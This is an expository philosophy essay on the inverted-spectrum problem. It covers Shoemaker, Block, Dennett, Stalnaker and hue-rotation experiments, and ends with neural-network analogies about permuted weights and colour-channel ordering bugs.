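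Shoemaker also argued that the idea of selection raises a difficulty for premise 1. Two perceivers with differently structured quality spaces could select the same surface property as a colour but place it in different similarity relations to other colours, so one colour would have two incompatible sets of relations. Kalderon considers the reply that a colour can have more than one qualitative nature. Similarities would then fix the nature that a colour presents to one kind of perceiver, and we could no longer say without qualification that they make it the colour it is.

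### Left and right

A symmetry between left and right is easier to accept than one between red and green, because reflecting a room changes none of the distances or angles in it. In *The Experience of Left and Right*, Lee uses the left-right symmetry to describe another kind of inversion, in which things on someone's left appear to him the way things on the right appear to other people.

Lee asks us to imagine an exact mirror image of his apartment. When the inverted man walks through the real apartment, his experience is like yours would be on the corresponding walk through the mirror version. For nobody to notice, all his senses must be inverted together. A ball that hits his left elbow feels to him the way a ball hitting your right elbow would feel to you, and bells on his left sound to him the way bells on your right would sound to you. The link between his intentions and his movements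 must also be reversed, or he would keep reaching the wrong way.

Lee argues that such a person is possible by drawing on an old dispute about gloves. Absolutists think that a left glove has an intrinsic property that a right glove lacks. Relationists think that left and right gloves differ only in which other gloves they match, so a glove and its mirror image are intrinsically the same. Lee first supposes that relationists are right and that the physical layout of the whole universe determines what everyone experiences.

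He illustrates the argument with a man called Striped Lefty, whose head is red on the left and white on the right. Whatever he sees leaves an image on his forehead, and his experience depends on where the image falls relative to the two colours. Striped Righty starts out as his mirror image.

| Viewer | Scene | Image on the red side | Image on the white side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped Lefty | Bed on the left, kite on the right | Bed | Kite |
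| Striped Lefty | Kite on the left, bed on the right | Kite | Bed |
| Striped Righty | Bed on the left, kite on the right | Kite | Bed |

Righty's state in the last row is the mirror image of Lefty's state in the second row. A relationist counts these as the same physical state, so the two experiences must be the same. So when both men look at the room with the bed on the left, Righty experiences it as Lefty would experience the reversed room.

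The argument depends on the stripes on Lefty's head. If Lefty's head were white all over, the image of a bed on the left and a kite on the right would be the mirror image of the one with the bed and kite swapped. A relationist would have to count the two images as the same state and conclude that Lefty could not experience the two rooms differently. So if relationists are right, anyone who experiences a room and its mirror image differently must have an asymmetrical body or brain.

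Lefty and Righty are a problem for any theory on which relations within experience fix everything, because every distance in the scene is the same for both men. However, they differ in how the scene lies relative to their stripes, and that is also a relation. A structuralist who includes relations to the body can therefore accept that their experiences differ without believing in an intrinsic quality of leftness. A stimulus-tied account could do the same by describing stimuli relative to the perceiver's body.

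Lee's mirror twin could be noticed. If Lefty already speaks English, an adult mirror copy of him will call his right hand "left" and find ordinary print backwards. The twin would be undetectable only if he had been built this way from birth and had learned the words from other people. Lee also notes that left and right are spatial relations, not sensory qualities, so a symmetry between them does not show that a space of colours could be symmetrical.

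### Emotional tone and the other senses

In an abstract, Campbell (2000) argues that the inverted spectrum is not a serious possibility. He thinks a colour quality consists partly of an emotional tone, which would be inverted with it. If red is stirring and green is restful, someone with red–green reversal should find a lawn stirring and a tomato restful. Emotions affect behaviour, so the inversion would probably be noticeable.

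Like the appeal to warmth, Campbell's appeal to emotional tone works only if the tone is part of the quality, and not something people learn from things such as blood and fire. Even if he is right about humans, we can imagine a creature that feels the same about two of its qualities, or feels nothing about either. He would need to show that two different qualities could never share an emotional tone, and this does not follow from tone being part of a quality.

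Campbell adds that the other senses lack the structure that undetectable inversion requires, which by analogy makes inversion less plausible in vision. Temperature may be closer to symmetrical than he allows. It runs from painful cold through a neutral middle to painful heat, so swapping warm and cold would leave pain at both ends. Shivering and sweating would still distinguish the two directions if they counted among the relations. Even if Campbell is right about the human senses, they are weak evidence about what other minds could be like.

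### Scrambling without symmetry

In *The scrambling theorem*, Hoffman (2006) tries to remove the need to find symmetrical minds. He argues that any one-to-one rearrangement of colour experiences is logically possible, even if the colour space has no symmetries. He concludes that experiences are not identical with functional relations, but leaves open whether those relations cause them.

The idea behind the proof is to change how a mind uses its experiences at the same time as the experiences themselves. Let *q*(*s*) be the quality that Nonvert gets from a stimulus *s*, and let *j*(*x*, *y*) be the difference he reports between things that give him the qualities *x* and *y*. Now choose any one-to-one mapping *f* of the qualities onto themselves. A second viewer gets *f*(*q*(*s*)) from the same stimulus, and her reports follow a new rule, *j*′, with

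*j*′(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) = *j*(*x*, *y*).

The two changes cancel out, so she reports the same difference as Nonvert for every pair of stimuli.

In Nonvert's invented hue circle, for example, blue is 26 steps from red and 34 from yellow. Suppose that *f* exchanges red with yellow and leaves green and blue alone, so it is not a symmetry of the circle. The second viewer gets the yellow quality from a tomato and the blue quality from the sky. Nonvert would report 34 steps between those qualities, but the second viewer's rule gives 26, the same number Nonvert reports for the tomato and the sky.

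The 26 might measure how different yellow and blue look to her. If so, her yellow has the resemblances to other colours that red normally has, and a structuralist will say that it is red under another name. Alternatively, yellow and blue might still look 34 steps apart to her although she says 26. Her behaviour then matches Nonvert's, but the relations among the qualities that things produce in her do not, so the case does not test structural individuation. She would also be wrong about many of her own experiences, which Sundström finds unacceptable.

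The same construction works in arithmetic. We can exchange 7 and 8 and redefine addition so that 6 + 1 = 8 and 8 + 1 = 7. Every calculation still comes out right, but most people would say that we had started writing "8" for 7, not that the number 8 might have come straight after 6. Hoffman's conclusion therefore requires experiences to have identities apart from their relations, as numbers would if each were some particular set. The theorem shows that this assumption is consistent with any pattern of behaviour, but gives no reason to accept it. Byrne and David Hilbert signalled their own doubts by putting "proof" in quotation marks in the title of their reply.

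### Why human asymmetries do not rescue functionalism

Cohen (1999), in *Why asymmetries in color space cannot save functionalism*, replies to Palmer, who had used asymmetries to narrow down the possible inversions. Cohen objects that Palmer's constraints still allow many other transformations. One example would leave the unique (unmixed) hues where they are and move every orange slightly towards red. This would pass a test that checked only whether unmixed hues stayed unmixed and lightness kept its order. However, more detailed measurements, such as counts of hue steps, could rule out many such transformations.

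Cohen's other objection is harder to answer with better data. The asymmetries result from how human visual systems happen to work, whereas functionalism is a theory of what mental states are in any creature. He concludes that functionalists are not entitled to rely on the asymmetries.

A functionalist could reply that the asymmetries are part of the functional role of human red, whatever produced them. This helps with humans, because red and green then have different roles. But a creature with a symmetrical space would still have two experiences with the same role, and the functionalist would need to explain what distinguishes them. Structuralists about qualities face the same problem. They can use the asymmetries of human colour space to define human red, but not to define the qualities of Shoemaker's perceiver or Block's creatures.

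### Qualities from outside the space

All the changes so far rearrange one set of qualities. Someone might instead have a colour space exactly like Nonvert's but filled with qualities Nonvert has never experienced. Sundström allows for this, since he counts cases where colours appear to another person in ways one would not recognise as colour as inversions. This kind of inversion needs no symmetry, because each new quality takes the position of an old one and has the same relations.

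| Change | Qualities involved | Relations among the qualities | Needs a symmetry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | The same set | Each quality keeps its relations to the others, once all have moved | Yes |
| Scrambling | The same set | Some qualities take over other qualities' relations, or behaviour stops matching them | No |
| Replacement | A new set | The new qualities have the same pattern of relations as the old | No |

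Replacement is difficult to use against structuralists, because they will deny that two sets of qualities could have exactly the same relations. They would say that the supposedly new qualities are the old ones. Anyone who defends replacement must therefore explain how the two sets differ. Ross reports that Shoemaker's answer is to identify individual qualities with properties of the nervous system. Critics object that describing a neural property explains why someone has one particular quality no better than describing the relations does.

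Heine, in *Against Character Constraints*, goes further by dropping the requirement that the new experiences have the same structure. She argues that any visible set of objects could be perceived accurately with any visual character. Many philosophers resist this for shape, because they find inverted shapes much harder to conceive of than inverted colours, and take this to show that spatial experience is specially suited to its objects. On Heine's principle, accurate perception does not require matching relations, so the structure of experience would not limit which experience could go with which scene.

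Replacement is more troubling for structuralists when both sets of qualities belong to one mind. Suppose a creature can distinguish nine greys and nine degrees of loudness, each in a line of equal steps, and no relation distinguishes the two lines. Filling the grey positions with loudness qualities looks like replacement if we consider only vision. In the creature's whole quality space, it is half of an exchange that swaps every grey with the corresponding loudness and preserves all the relations. The creature can tell seeing the fourth grey from hearing the fourth loudness, so a structuralist cannot dismiss the difference as an invention of those who believe in intrinsic qualities.

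## Inversion within one subject and the test of memory

A creature that has both greys and loudnesses can compare its two sets of qualities directly, which Locke's two men cannot do. Wittgenstein's speaker, to whom everything red looks blue one morning, falls between these cases because he has had both arrangements of colours, but at different times, and so needs memory to compare them. Most people would believe him, because he has always used "red" and "blue" as they do.

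In 1982 Shoemaker argued that anyone who accepts this case should also accept Locke's. Stern, in *Wittgenstein on the Inverted Spectrum*, explains the argument using a man called Fred, whose colours become inverted one day while everyone else's stay the same. Fred's colour experience must then differ from other people's either before that day or after it. Shoemaker saw no reason why it could differ for part of his life but not for all of it. Wittgenstein had noticed the difficulty himself, writing that the idea of seeing red loses its use if we can never know whether other people see something utterly different. He called this "a very serious situation".

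### From one morning to a whole life

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the argument into four steps, each of which is meant to make the next one plausible:

1. *Overnight change.* A person wakes up to find that red things look the way green things used to look, and vice versa.
2. *Relearned words.* The person goes back to calling tomatoes "red", but remembers that they used to look different.
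3. *Lost memory.* The person forgets how things used to look, and now behaves as if the amnesia had struck without any inversion.
4. *Inversion from birth.* Someone could be in this condition for a whole life, and nobody's behaviour would reveal it.

Block (1995), in *Qualia*, explains why defenders of inversion start with one person. Suppose red things cause one pattern of activity in Nonvert's visual cortex and a different pattern in Invert's, and the two patterns are swapped for green things. A functionalist can say the two patterns are different ways of producing the same experience, since each makes the person who has it say "red" and group tomatoes with blood. Block thinks a defender of inversion has no good answer to this when comparing two people. If the inversion happens during one person's life, however, that person can testify that something has changed.

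That testimony is the main support for the first step. The second step is plausible because people can learn new ways of speaking. Ross describes a patient who at first has to make an effort to call strawberries "red", and decades later does so without thinking, but still regards their appearance as an odd sort of illusion. Block considers this the weakest point in the story, because how red things look might change along with the person's responses to them.

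The third step assumes that forgetting how something used to look does not alter how it looks now. In Block's *Wittgenstein and Qualia*, the person has a surgical inversion at 18 and by 60 remembers nothing from before 50. But an amnesiac has no sense that anything is wrong, so a critic can ask why we should think something is wrong. The asymmetries in colour space raise another problem, because exchanging Nonvert's red and green would change how many hues he can distinguish between tomatoes and lemons, and forgetting the operation would not undo that.

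The fourth step only extends the condition from part of a life to all of it, but it compares one person with another. Stern translates a story by Wittgenstein meant to make such comparisons seem strange. In the story, everyone has had a board of colour samples since birth, and each child secretly writes the colour names beside the samples. One man turns out to have written "red" beside the green sample. He checks his board whenever he uses a colour word, and he uses them all correctly. Wittgenstein asks why the place where he looks on the board should decide what he means by "red".

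According to Stern, John Canfield objects to an earlier part of the argument, where Block already pictures the first morning as an exchange of private mental items and so assumes what the later steps are meant to establish. Ma (2021), in *The Inverted Spectrum, Qualia, and Wittgenstein's Grammatical Analysis*, also accuses Block of begging the question. But the first step does not require picturing such an exchange. If colour space has no symmetries, a structuralist can say that the tomato's quality used to occupy one position and now occupies another.

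### Two operations with the same result

Dennett (1988), in *Quining Qualia*, argues that even on the first morning, the person cannot tell from the experience whether the qualities or the links to memory have been inverted. He imagines two operations that a malicious surgeon might perform overnight. In one, the surgeon inverts a channel early in the visual system, perhaps in the optic nerve, and so exchanges the qualities. In the other, the surgeon leaves vision alone and inverts the links through which the person compares today's colours with remembered ones. The qualities then stay the same, but the person reacts to them as if they had changed. After either operation, the person wakes up and says that the grass has turned red.

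Dennett compares memory to a cable between two people. Suppose a machine feeds your visual experience into someone else's brain, and she reports that the sky looks yellow. A technician then turns the plug around, and she reports that it looks blue. The technician can only decide which way the plug should go by checking which way makes the two people's reports agree, so the machine cannot be used to find out whether their qualities differ. Dennett thinks that someone who relies on memory to compare today's experiences with yesterday's has the same problem.

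Behavioural and physiological evidence can help check a person's report of how their experience has changed. Dennett imagines two coffee tasters who used to love their company's coffee and no longer do. Chase says that the coffee tastes the same but his standards have changed, whereas Sanborn says that his standards are the same but the taste has changed. If Chase could not recognise a coffee he had tasted a few minutes earlier, we would have little reason to trust his comparison of today's taste with that of six years ago. If physiologists found damage early in Sanborn's taste pathways, that would support his account.

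But Dennett thinks such evidence is no longer enough once people adapt. Suppose that surgery makes sugar taste salty to Chase, and that he gradually recovers until he calls sugar sweet and behaves as he did before. Physiologists trace the recovery to the process that compares present tastes with remembered ones. Perhaps sugar still tastes salty to him, but he now misremembers how it used to taste. Or perhaps the comparison takes place before the taste quality arises, so sugar tastes sweet again. Dennett argues that no amount of detail about the mechanism would let us decide between these accounts, because it would not show whether the taste quality arises before or after the comparison with memory.

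### What Shoemaker and Block can say

Block rejects Dennett's assumption that anyone who believes in qualia must think people cannot be wrong about them. Block thinks people can have false beliefs about their own qualia, and that science can investigate what qualia are. The patient on the first morning may therefore be unable to say which operation was performed, even though there is a fact about which it was. Dennett would answer that we then know our qualities no more intimately than we know the temperature of a room. This is awkward for anyone who thinks introspection is infallible, but neither Block nor a structuralist has to think so.

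On Shoemaker's view, each colour quality is a property of the nervous system. Dennett's first operation would change which of these properties a tomato produces, and his second would not, so researchers could in principle tell the two operations apart by examining the brain. The case of the recovered taster is harder because researchers must first know which neural property is the quality. They could look for it in people with intact memories by finding the activity that best explains how those people compare colours side by side. Dennett could still ask why that activity, rather than activity at some later stage, should count as the quality.

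Ross raises a different problem for Shoemaker. Suppose the surgeon examines the inverted patient years later and finds that the brain has undone the operation, yet the patient insists that red things still look the way green things used to. This seems to show that the same neural properties can go with different qualities. But something in the brain must cause the patient's report, so the brain cannot be entirely as it was. Dennett's second operation suggests that the remaining difference might be in memory, which has not recovered even though vision has.

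The asymmetries of human colour space also allow a test that does not depend on remembering any quality. Suppose that before the surgery Nonvert wrote down that he could distinguish 20 steps of hue between tomatoes and lemons. If the surgeon exchanged his red and green qualities, he would count 16. If the surgeon altered only his memory links, he would still count 20, because he compares the hues while looking at them. The test would not work in a perfectly symmetrical space, and it works in ours only if the asymmetry arises later in the visual system than the crossed channel. Still, it shows that Dennett's two operations can have different effects on what a person can do.

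### Comparing within a person but not between people

Someone can accept that one person's colour experience could invert and still reject the step to inversion between people. On the Frege–Schlick view, it makes sense to ask whether tomatoes look to Fred as they did yesterday, but not whether they look to Fred as they look to anyone else. Moritz Schlick was a logical positivist, and the positivists held that a claim nobody could verify is meaningless. Stern denies that Wittgenstein held the Frege–Schlick view, because Wittgenstein asks us to imagine the change happening to another person.

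Robert Stalnaker defends the view without relying on the positivists' theory of meaning. Speaks (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of phenomenal character*, explains that Stalnaker takes talk about the character of an experience to be about its relations to the same subject's other experiences, rather than about something the experience has on its own. One of his analogies is the utility numbers that economists use to represent preferences. If Ann's utilities for tea, coffee and wine are 0, 1 and 3, the numbers 10, 20 and 40 would represent her preferences just as well. On either scale, the step from coffee to wine is worth twice as much to her as the step from tea to coffee. But we cannot tell from the numbers whether wine is worth more to Ann than to Bob. His other analogy is a relational theory of space, on which a thing's location consists in its relations to other things.

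Stalnaker also appeals to what he calls Shoemaker's paradox, which arises if we compare different people's experiences by their underlying brain states but one person's experiences by what that person can tell apart. Suppose that tomatoes produce brain state X in both Ann and Bob. Overnight, Ann's brain changes so that tomatoes produce state Y, but she notices no difference. Her experience today therefore counts as the same as yesterday's, which was the same as Bob's. Bob's has not changed, so Ann's should still match his, yet by the brain-state standard it differs. Giving up comparisons between people avoids the contradiction.

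Speaks suggests giving up the brain-state standard instead. We know how an experience seems to us, even if we can't easily describe it, so we know that another person's experience would have to seem *this* way to have the same character. Stalnaker can reply that "this way" gets its meaning from the speaker's other experiences, much as a position in relational space depends on other things. Lycan (2007), in *Stalnaker on zombies*, sides with Shoemaker about comparisons between people but leaves Shoemaker to defend the view.

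Structuralists agree with Stalnaker that relations matter, but they need not accept his conclusion. Ann's utility scale can be shifted or stretched freely, whereas a colour space with no symmetries can be mapped onto another of the same shape in only one way. Structuralists can therefore say that two people's qualities are the same when they occupy the same position in each person's space. Stalnaker's analogies are more persuasive for symmetrical spaces, where two people's qualities can be matched equally well in several ways.

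The Frege–Schlick view also requires a firm basis for comparing qualities within one person, and Dennett says there is none. A defender could answer that the person's own discriminations over time settle whether a quality has changed. If so, Dennett's two operations would have the same effect on the person's qualities, because they produce the same judgements. Tampering with someone's memory would then be enough to change how the colours compare.

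### Living with rotated hues

Grush, Jaswal and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Adaptation to a Remapped Spectrum*, tested what happens when someone lives with exchanged colours. A camera on a bicycle helmet sent pictures to a laptop, which rotated every hue by 120 degrees and displayed the result in sealed goggles. Red things looked blue, blue things looked green, and green things looked red. The only participants were two of the investigators. One wore the equipment for several hours at a time over a week. The other, JK, wore it for six days without seeing anything in its normal colours. He slept in a blindfold and showered in the dark with his eyes closed.

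At first, objects visibly changed colour when someone switched on a light or turned them around. The visual system normally compensates for changes in the light falling on an object, an ability called colour constancy, and both men regained it within days. When JK took off the goggles, he had temporarily lost colour constancy for ordinary colours, and he spent several minutes flipping a light switch and watching the room change.

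Their reactions to food also partly adapted. The rotation made dishes they normally liked look worse than dishes they normally disliked, but by the end the appealing dishes had regained about half their lost ratings. Another test used the memory colour effect, in which people asked to make a picture of a banana grey usually make it slightly blue, apparently because they expect bananas to be yellow. JK's settings, averaged over several familiar objects, were 3.5 per cent away from grey before the rotation and 0.5 per cent afterwards.

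The colours did not seem to change back. Both men said throughout that stop signs looked blue and broccoli looked red. They quickly became good at picking up the green block when asked, but doing so still felt like translating. JK showed no significant adaptation on a test of how automatically he named colours.

Twice, however, JK panicked because everything suddenly looked normal and he thought the equipment had stopped rotating the colours. He then saw that his hand was purplish and realised that the equipment was working. He described the experience as the loss of a "this is weird" signal. A tomato can look normal because it looks red again, or because the viewer has become used to blue tomatoes. Relearned words, better food ratings and the loss of surprise fit either explanation. The change in the memory colour effect could even mean that JK was beginning to misremember what yellow looked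 like, which would be a mild form of Dennett's second operation.

JK's return to normal vision is more informative. If tomatoes had come to look red through the goggles, they should have looked wrong when he took the goggles off. Instead, he wrote that it was nice for food to "look and taste right". This supports the two men's reports that their colour experience had not adapted. But neither man wore the equipment for more than a week, and both knew what the experiment was testing.

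In *An investigation of perceptual experience in hue-rotated Altered Reality*, Konakanchi, Bosten and colleagues (2025) used a virtual-reality headset to rotate hues by 120 or 240 degrees while people went about everyday activities for four hours. Outside the headset, the participants' choices of unique yellow and unique blue did not shift, and they sorted coloured chips under different lights as well as before. These tests rely less on long-term memory, because a person looking for unique yellow judges whether the light looks reddish or greenish at that moment. The results suggest that the participants did not adapt to the rotation, although four hours may have been too short for them to do so.

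People adapt more easily to coloured filters than to hue rotation. *Visual mode switching learned through repeated adaptation to color* explains that when people wear red-tinted glasses, the reddishness fades over time. A filter shifts the whole scene towards one colour, so the visual system can largely compensate by responding less to that colour. A hue rotation leaves greys grey and moves different hues in different directions, so no single such correction would undo it.

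None of these experiments produced an undetectable inversion. A turn of 120 degrees is not one of the three reversals, and the participants could describe the change. The experiments are relevant mostly to the second step of the argument. They suggest that people can begin to adapt their behaviour without the colours changing back, but they do not show what would happen over decades. Partly to avoid these doubts about adaptation and memory, Block also devised the Inverted Earth case, in which inverting lenses and oppositely coloured surroundings cancel out.

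### A stored code for a tomato

A simple machine reproduces Dennett's two operations, whether or not it has sensory qualities. Suppose a network represents each colour by three numbers and stores the code (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) for a ripe tomato. It also stores (1, 0, 0) for the word "red" and (0, 1, 0) for "green". It describes a colour by finding the word with the nearest code, and it checks for a change by measuring the distance between the tomato's incoming code and the stored one.

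An engineer can swap the first two numbers in the incoming codes, in all the stored codes (including those for the words), or in both.

| Codes exchanged | Incoming tomato | Stored tomato | Distance | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) | 0 | Red now, red before |
| Incoming only | (0.2, 0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.99 | Green now, red before |
| Stored only | (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.9, 0.1) | 0.99 | Green now, red before |
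| Both | (0.2, 0.9, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.9, 0.1) | 0 | Red now, red before |

The second and third rows correspond to Dennett's two operations. When the engineer exchanges only the stored codes, the tomato's incoming code is unchanged, but it is now nearest to the stored code for "green". The network therefore gives the same output as when the engineer exchanges only the incoming codes. In the last row, the network still outputs a match even though every code has changed. Its output depends only on the distances between incoming and stored codes, and making the same exchange in both sets preserves those distances.

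The engineer can tell the four cases apart by checking a backup of the stored codes and a log of the incoming ones, as long as nobody has altered either. A photograph of the tomato would not help, because the network would receive it through the same exchanged channels and give it the same code as the real tomato. Likewise, a patient after the surgery would learn nothing by holding a tomato next to an old paint chip that used to match it, because the two would still match.

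Nonvert's note of 20 hue steps can help because the surgery changes the number he counts but not the number on the paper. In a symmetrical space the two numbers would match, and he would have only his memory of how tomatoes used to look. He can detect the swap from that memory only if the swap has not changed it, and someone inverted from birth has no such memory.

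## Inverted Earth and swapped colour channels in machine vision

The philosopher David Cole argues, in an abstract that Simon Fraser University reproduces, that if someone's colours inverted overnight, functionalism would predict that the old qualities would return once behaviour was back to normal. Only an inversion that outlasted the adaptation would count against functionalism. Block's *Inverted Earth* (1990) avoids this problem by changing a person's surroundings while keeping her inner states the same, so she has nothing to adapt to.

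### A planet with complementary colours

Inverted Earth differs from our planet in two ways. Everything on it has the complementary colour of its counterpart here, so the sky is yellow, grass is red and fire hydrants are green, though snow is still white and coal black. The inhabitants' colour words also have the opposite meanings, so they call their green hydrants "red".

Scientists drug a woman on Earth and put lenses in her eyes that turn every colour into its complement. They recolour her body so that it will look normal to her, and take her to Inverted Earth, where she replaces her counterpart. When she wakes, she looks up at a yellow sky. The lenses make the light reaching her retinas the same as light from a blue sky, so her brain enters the state it always has under a clear sky. She notices nothing odd and calls the sky "blue", as her neighbours do.

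At first she is wrong about nearly every colour, since she means blue by "blue" and the sky there is yellow. Block thinks this changes with time, and borrows an analogy from the philosopher Martin Davies. A traveller who could recognise Margaret Thatcher would at first mistake Thatcher's double on Inverted Earth for her, but after many years the traveller's thoughts about "Thatcher" would be about the double. Similarly, after fifty years among people who use "blue" to mean yellow, the woman means yellow by it too, and what she says about the sky is true.

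Block holds that what the traveller's experiences and words represent has changed, but that the sky has looked the same to her throughout. The notes *inverted earth* (2009) explain that this is mainly an argument against the view that experiences with the same character must represent the same colours, but that it can also be used against representationalism. A lawn on Earth and a hydrant on Inverted Earth are both green. After fifty years, the traveller's experience represents the hydrant as green, as her experience of the lawn once did, but the hydrant gives her the red quality instead of the green one she had from the lawn.

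### Roles that stop at the skin

Functionalists define an experience by its causes and effects, but they disagree about how far these extend. A "short-arm" role includes only what happens within the body, from the stimulation of the retina to the movement of muscles. A "long-arm" role also includes things in the world. On a long-arm theory, an experience has the red quality if red things cause it in the right circumstances and the person uses it to think about and deal with red things.

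Inverted Earth is a counterexample only to the long-arm theory. The traveller's short-arm roles have not changed, so a short-arm functionalist can agree with Block that her qualities have not changed either. But a long-arm functionalist must say that after fifty years the hydrant gives her the green quality, because green things now cause that experience and she uses it to deal with green things.

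The traveller would notice nothing even if her colour space were asymmetrical, because the lenses exactly undo the planet's colour inversion. Asymmetries matter when we compare long-arm roles. If her hue circle is like Nonvert's invented one, she can distinguish 20 steps between hydrants and lemons on either planet. Hydrants are green and lemons are blue on Inverted Earth, but on Earth she could distinguish only 18 steps between green and blue things. Her hydrant experience has therefore not taken over the whole role of her old experience of green. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes more generally that a sufficiently detailed long-arm theory might not imply that her qualities have changed. Block replies, as he does about the inverted spectrum, that the possibility of creatures without our irregularities would be enough to refute functionalism.

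Lightness is also a problem, because if the lenses change only hue, a vivid, dark blue lemon will look brown to the traveller, not yellow. One could also swap light and dark on the planet, but Broackes argues, in another of the Simon Fraser University abstracts, that such a swap is especially hard to make coherent. For example, turning off a lamp there would have to brighten the room, so that the lenses could make it look dark.

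### What externalists say about the traveller

Externalists about experience think that what an experience represents depends partly on the person's surroundings. *Color, Externalism, and Switch Cases* (Bain 2007) describes three versions of this view. On all three, a brain state represents red if it would occur when, and because, something red was in view, but they differ about the circumstances in which this must hold. The table shows what the traveller's experience of a hydrant represents on each version.

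| Circumstances that count | Before the journey | Just after it | Fifty years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those typical for her | Red | Red | Green |
| Those in which human vision evolved | Red | Red | Red |
| Those free of interference | Red | Red | Red |

A representationalist who accepts the version in the first row must say that the hydrant's quality changes from red to green although nothing relevant in her brain changes. Bartlett points out in *On the correct treatment of Inverted Earth* that Gilbert Harman invented the case in 1982 to illustrate this claim, so Block used Harman's own example against him.

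Michael Tye and William Lycan suggest that the traveller would not notice such a change because her memories change too. When she recalls a hydrant on Earth, her memory now represents it as green, so it matches the hydrant in front of her. Block objects that this assumes about memory what externalists are supposed to establish about experience. Bartlett thinks Block cannot simply assume the opposite either, but that externalists need a positive reason to believe the qualities change.

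Bartlett compares the case with Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, where a different liquid takes the place of water. Many people accept that someone there has thoughts about that liquid, even if that person is internally identical to a counterpart on Earth. Few people react similarly to Inverted Earth, because they expect someone would notice if the sky stopped looking blue and started looking yellow. I think Bartlett is right that this leaves the externalist in a weak position. Changing memories could explain why someone fails to notice a change, but they give no reason to think the change occurred.

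Tye eventually gave up this version of externalism for another reason. He could not explain what the sky would look like during the transition from blue to yellow, though this did not trouble Lycan.

The other two versions avoid the transition. Fred Dretske ties the content of an experience to what the visual system evolved to detect, which moving to another planet does not change. Tye's later account excludes circumstances in which someone has interfered with the system, for example by inserting lenses. Both philosophers can agree with Block that the sky looks the same to the traveller. But they must then say that her experiences misrepresent the colour of hydrants for the rest of her life, even though she correctly calls hydrants "red" in the local language.

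The evolutionary version also has difficulty with Donald Davidson's example of an exact duplicate of a person that forms by chance in a swamp. The duplicate has no ancestors, so its visual states would apparently represent no colours, and a representationalist would have to say that its experience has no colour qualities.

*On the Asymmetry between Twin Earth and Inverted Earth* questions whether even the meanings of the traveller's words would change. A newcomer to Twin Earth can see the strange liquid, but the lenses prevent a newcomer to Inverted Earth from seeing the colours of things, and it is implausible that time alone would change this.

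This reply is less convincing when nobody has inserted any lenses. Bain imagines an undiscovered population on Earth who evolved with an extra layer of cornea that works like an inverting lens. When Len, a member of this population, looks at a red cube, his brain goes into the state that an ordinary person's would on seeing something green. But Len uses colour words as other people do and distinguishes colours just as finely. Bain sees no possible grounds for saying that either Len or the ordinary person sees the cube's colour wrongly, and concludes that it looks red to both. All three versions in the table support this conclusion.

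On a stimulus-tied account, what the traveller experiences depends on what counts as the stimulus. If the stimulus is the light reaching her retinas, nothing has changed. If it is the hydrant, the quality that lets her tell green hydrants from slightly bluer ones is the green quality, and she would have acquired it as soon as she opened her eyes on Inverted Earth, not after fifty years.

### A network with permuted weights

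An image-recognition network allows an exact version of the case. Whether such networks have any sensory qualities is a separate question, and what follows supposes for the sake of argument that they do. For each pixel, the network receives three numbers, *x* = (*r*, *g*, *b*), for the amounts of red, green and blue light. A unit in its first layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant *c*, and applies a fixed function σ:

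*a* = σ(*w*₁*r* + *w*₂*g* + *w*₃*b* + *c*)

Real units usually do this for a patch of several pixels, but the same reasoning applies to each pixel. Let *P* exchange the red and blue channels, so that *Px* = (*b*, *g*, *r*). To make a twin, an engineer copies the network and exchanges the weights *w*₁ and *w*₃. Given the exchanged pixel, the twin's unit computes

σ(*w*₃*b* + *w*₂*g* + *w*₁*r* + *c*) = *a*.

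If *W* is the table of weights for the whole first layer, the twin's table is *W*′ = *WP*⁻¹, and

*W*′(*Px*) = *WP*⁻¹*Px* = *Wx*.

The next layer therefore receives the same numbers in both networks, and so does every layer after it. On exchanged images, the twin has exactly the activations that the original has on ordinary ones. (If the original subtracts a different average from each channel beforehand, the engineer must exchange those averages too.)

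Suppose a unit has weights (2, −1, −1) and a constant of zero. The table gives its total for a tomato pixel before the function σ is applied.

| Network | Ordinary pixel (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) | Exchanged pixel (0.1, 0.2, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, weights (2, −1, −1) | 1.5 | −0.9 |
| Twin, weights (−1, −1, 2) | −0.9 | 1.5 |

The images with swapped channels correspond to Inverted Earth, and the factor *P*⁻¹ in the twin's weights corresponds to the lenses. As with the traveller, the cancellation requires no symmetry, so it would work for any reversible mixing of the three channels, however irregular the network's activations are. No quality has changed position relative to the others, so this is not the exchange that the inversion test requires.

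On a purely relational account, the twin's qualities on exchanged images are the same as the original's on ordinary images, because all the relations among the activations are the same. On a stimulus-tied account, whether they match depends on how the exchange came about. The twin's camera may be pointing at an ordinary red tomato but sending its channels in a different order, or the camera may be normal and the tomato blue. The twin receives the same numbers either way. The table shows whether its quality matches the one the original gets from a red tomato.

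| What fixes the quality | Red tomato, channels reordered | Blue tomato, normal camera |
|---|---|---|
| Relations among activations | Same | Same |
| Relations and the object's colour | Same | Different |
| Relations and the numbers received | Different | Different |

The last row is hard to believe, since the order of the numbers is only a convention for storing images. But to accept the row above it, we have to decide that the camera lies between the network and its stimuli, rather than treating the camera's output as the stimulus. A person's skin is a natural place for Block to end the short arm, but a network has no such obvious boundary.

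### Channels in the wrong order

Programmers often swap the colour channels by accident, without changing the network's weights. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019) explains that OpenCV, a widely used image library, orders the channels blue, green, red (BGR) for historical reasons. The machine-learning framework Caffe uses the same order, but TensorFlow and PyTorch use red, green, blue (RGB). If a program loads images in one order and passes them to a network trained on the other, it runs without a warning but gets some of the answers wrong.

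How much swapping the channels reduces accuracy depends on what the network has to recognise. *ML-EXray* (2021) compared common errors in preparing images for networks on mobile devices. It ranked the wrong channel order as more serious than the wrong resizing method, which changed accuracy by 1 to 3 per cent, but less serious than putting the pixel values on the wrong scale, which could reduce accuracy by up to 20 per cent.

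Accuracy falls much further for some categories. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports the effect of two reorderings, each moving all three colour channels, on images the network had originally classified correctly. Of 35 images of oranges, the network still classified one correctly after the first reordering and none after the second. Of 48 images of goldfinches, it classified none correctly after the first and three after the second. It misclassified all 31 images of redbones, a breed of reddish dog, after both reorderings.

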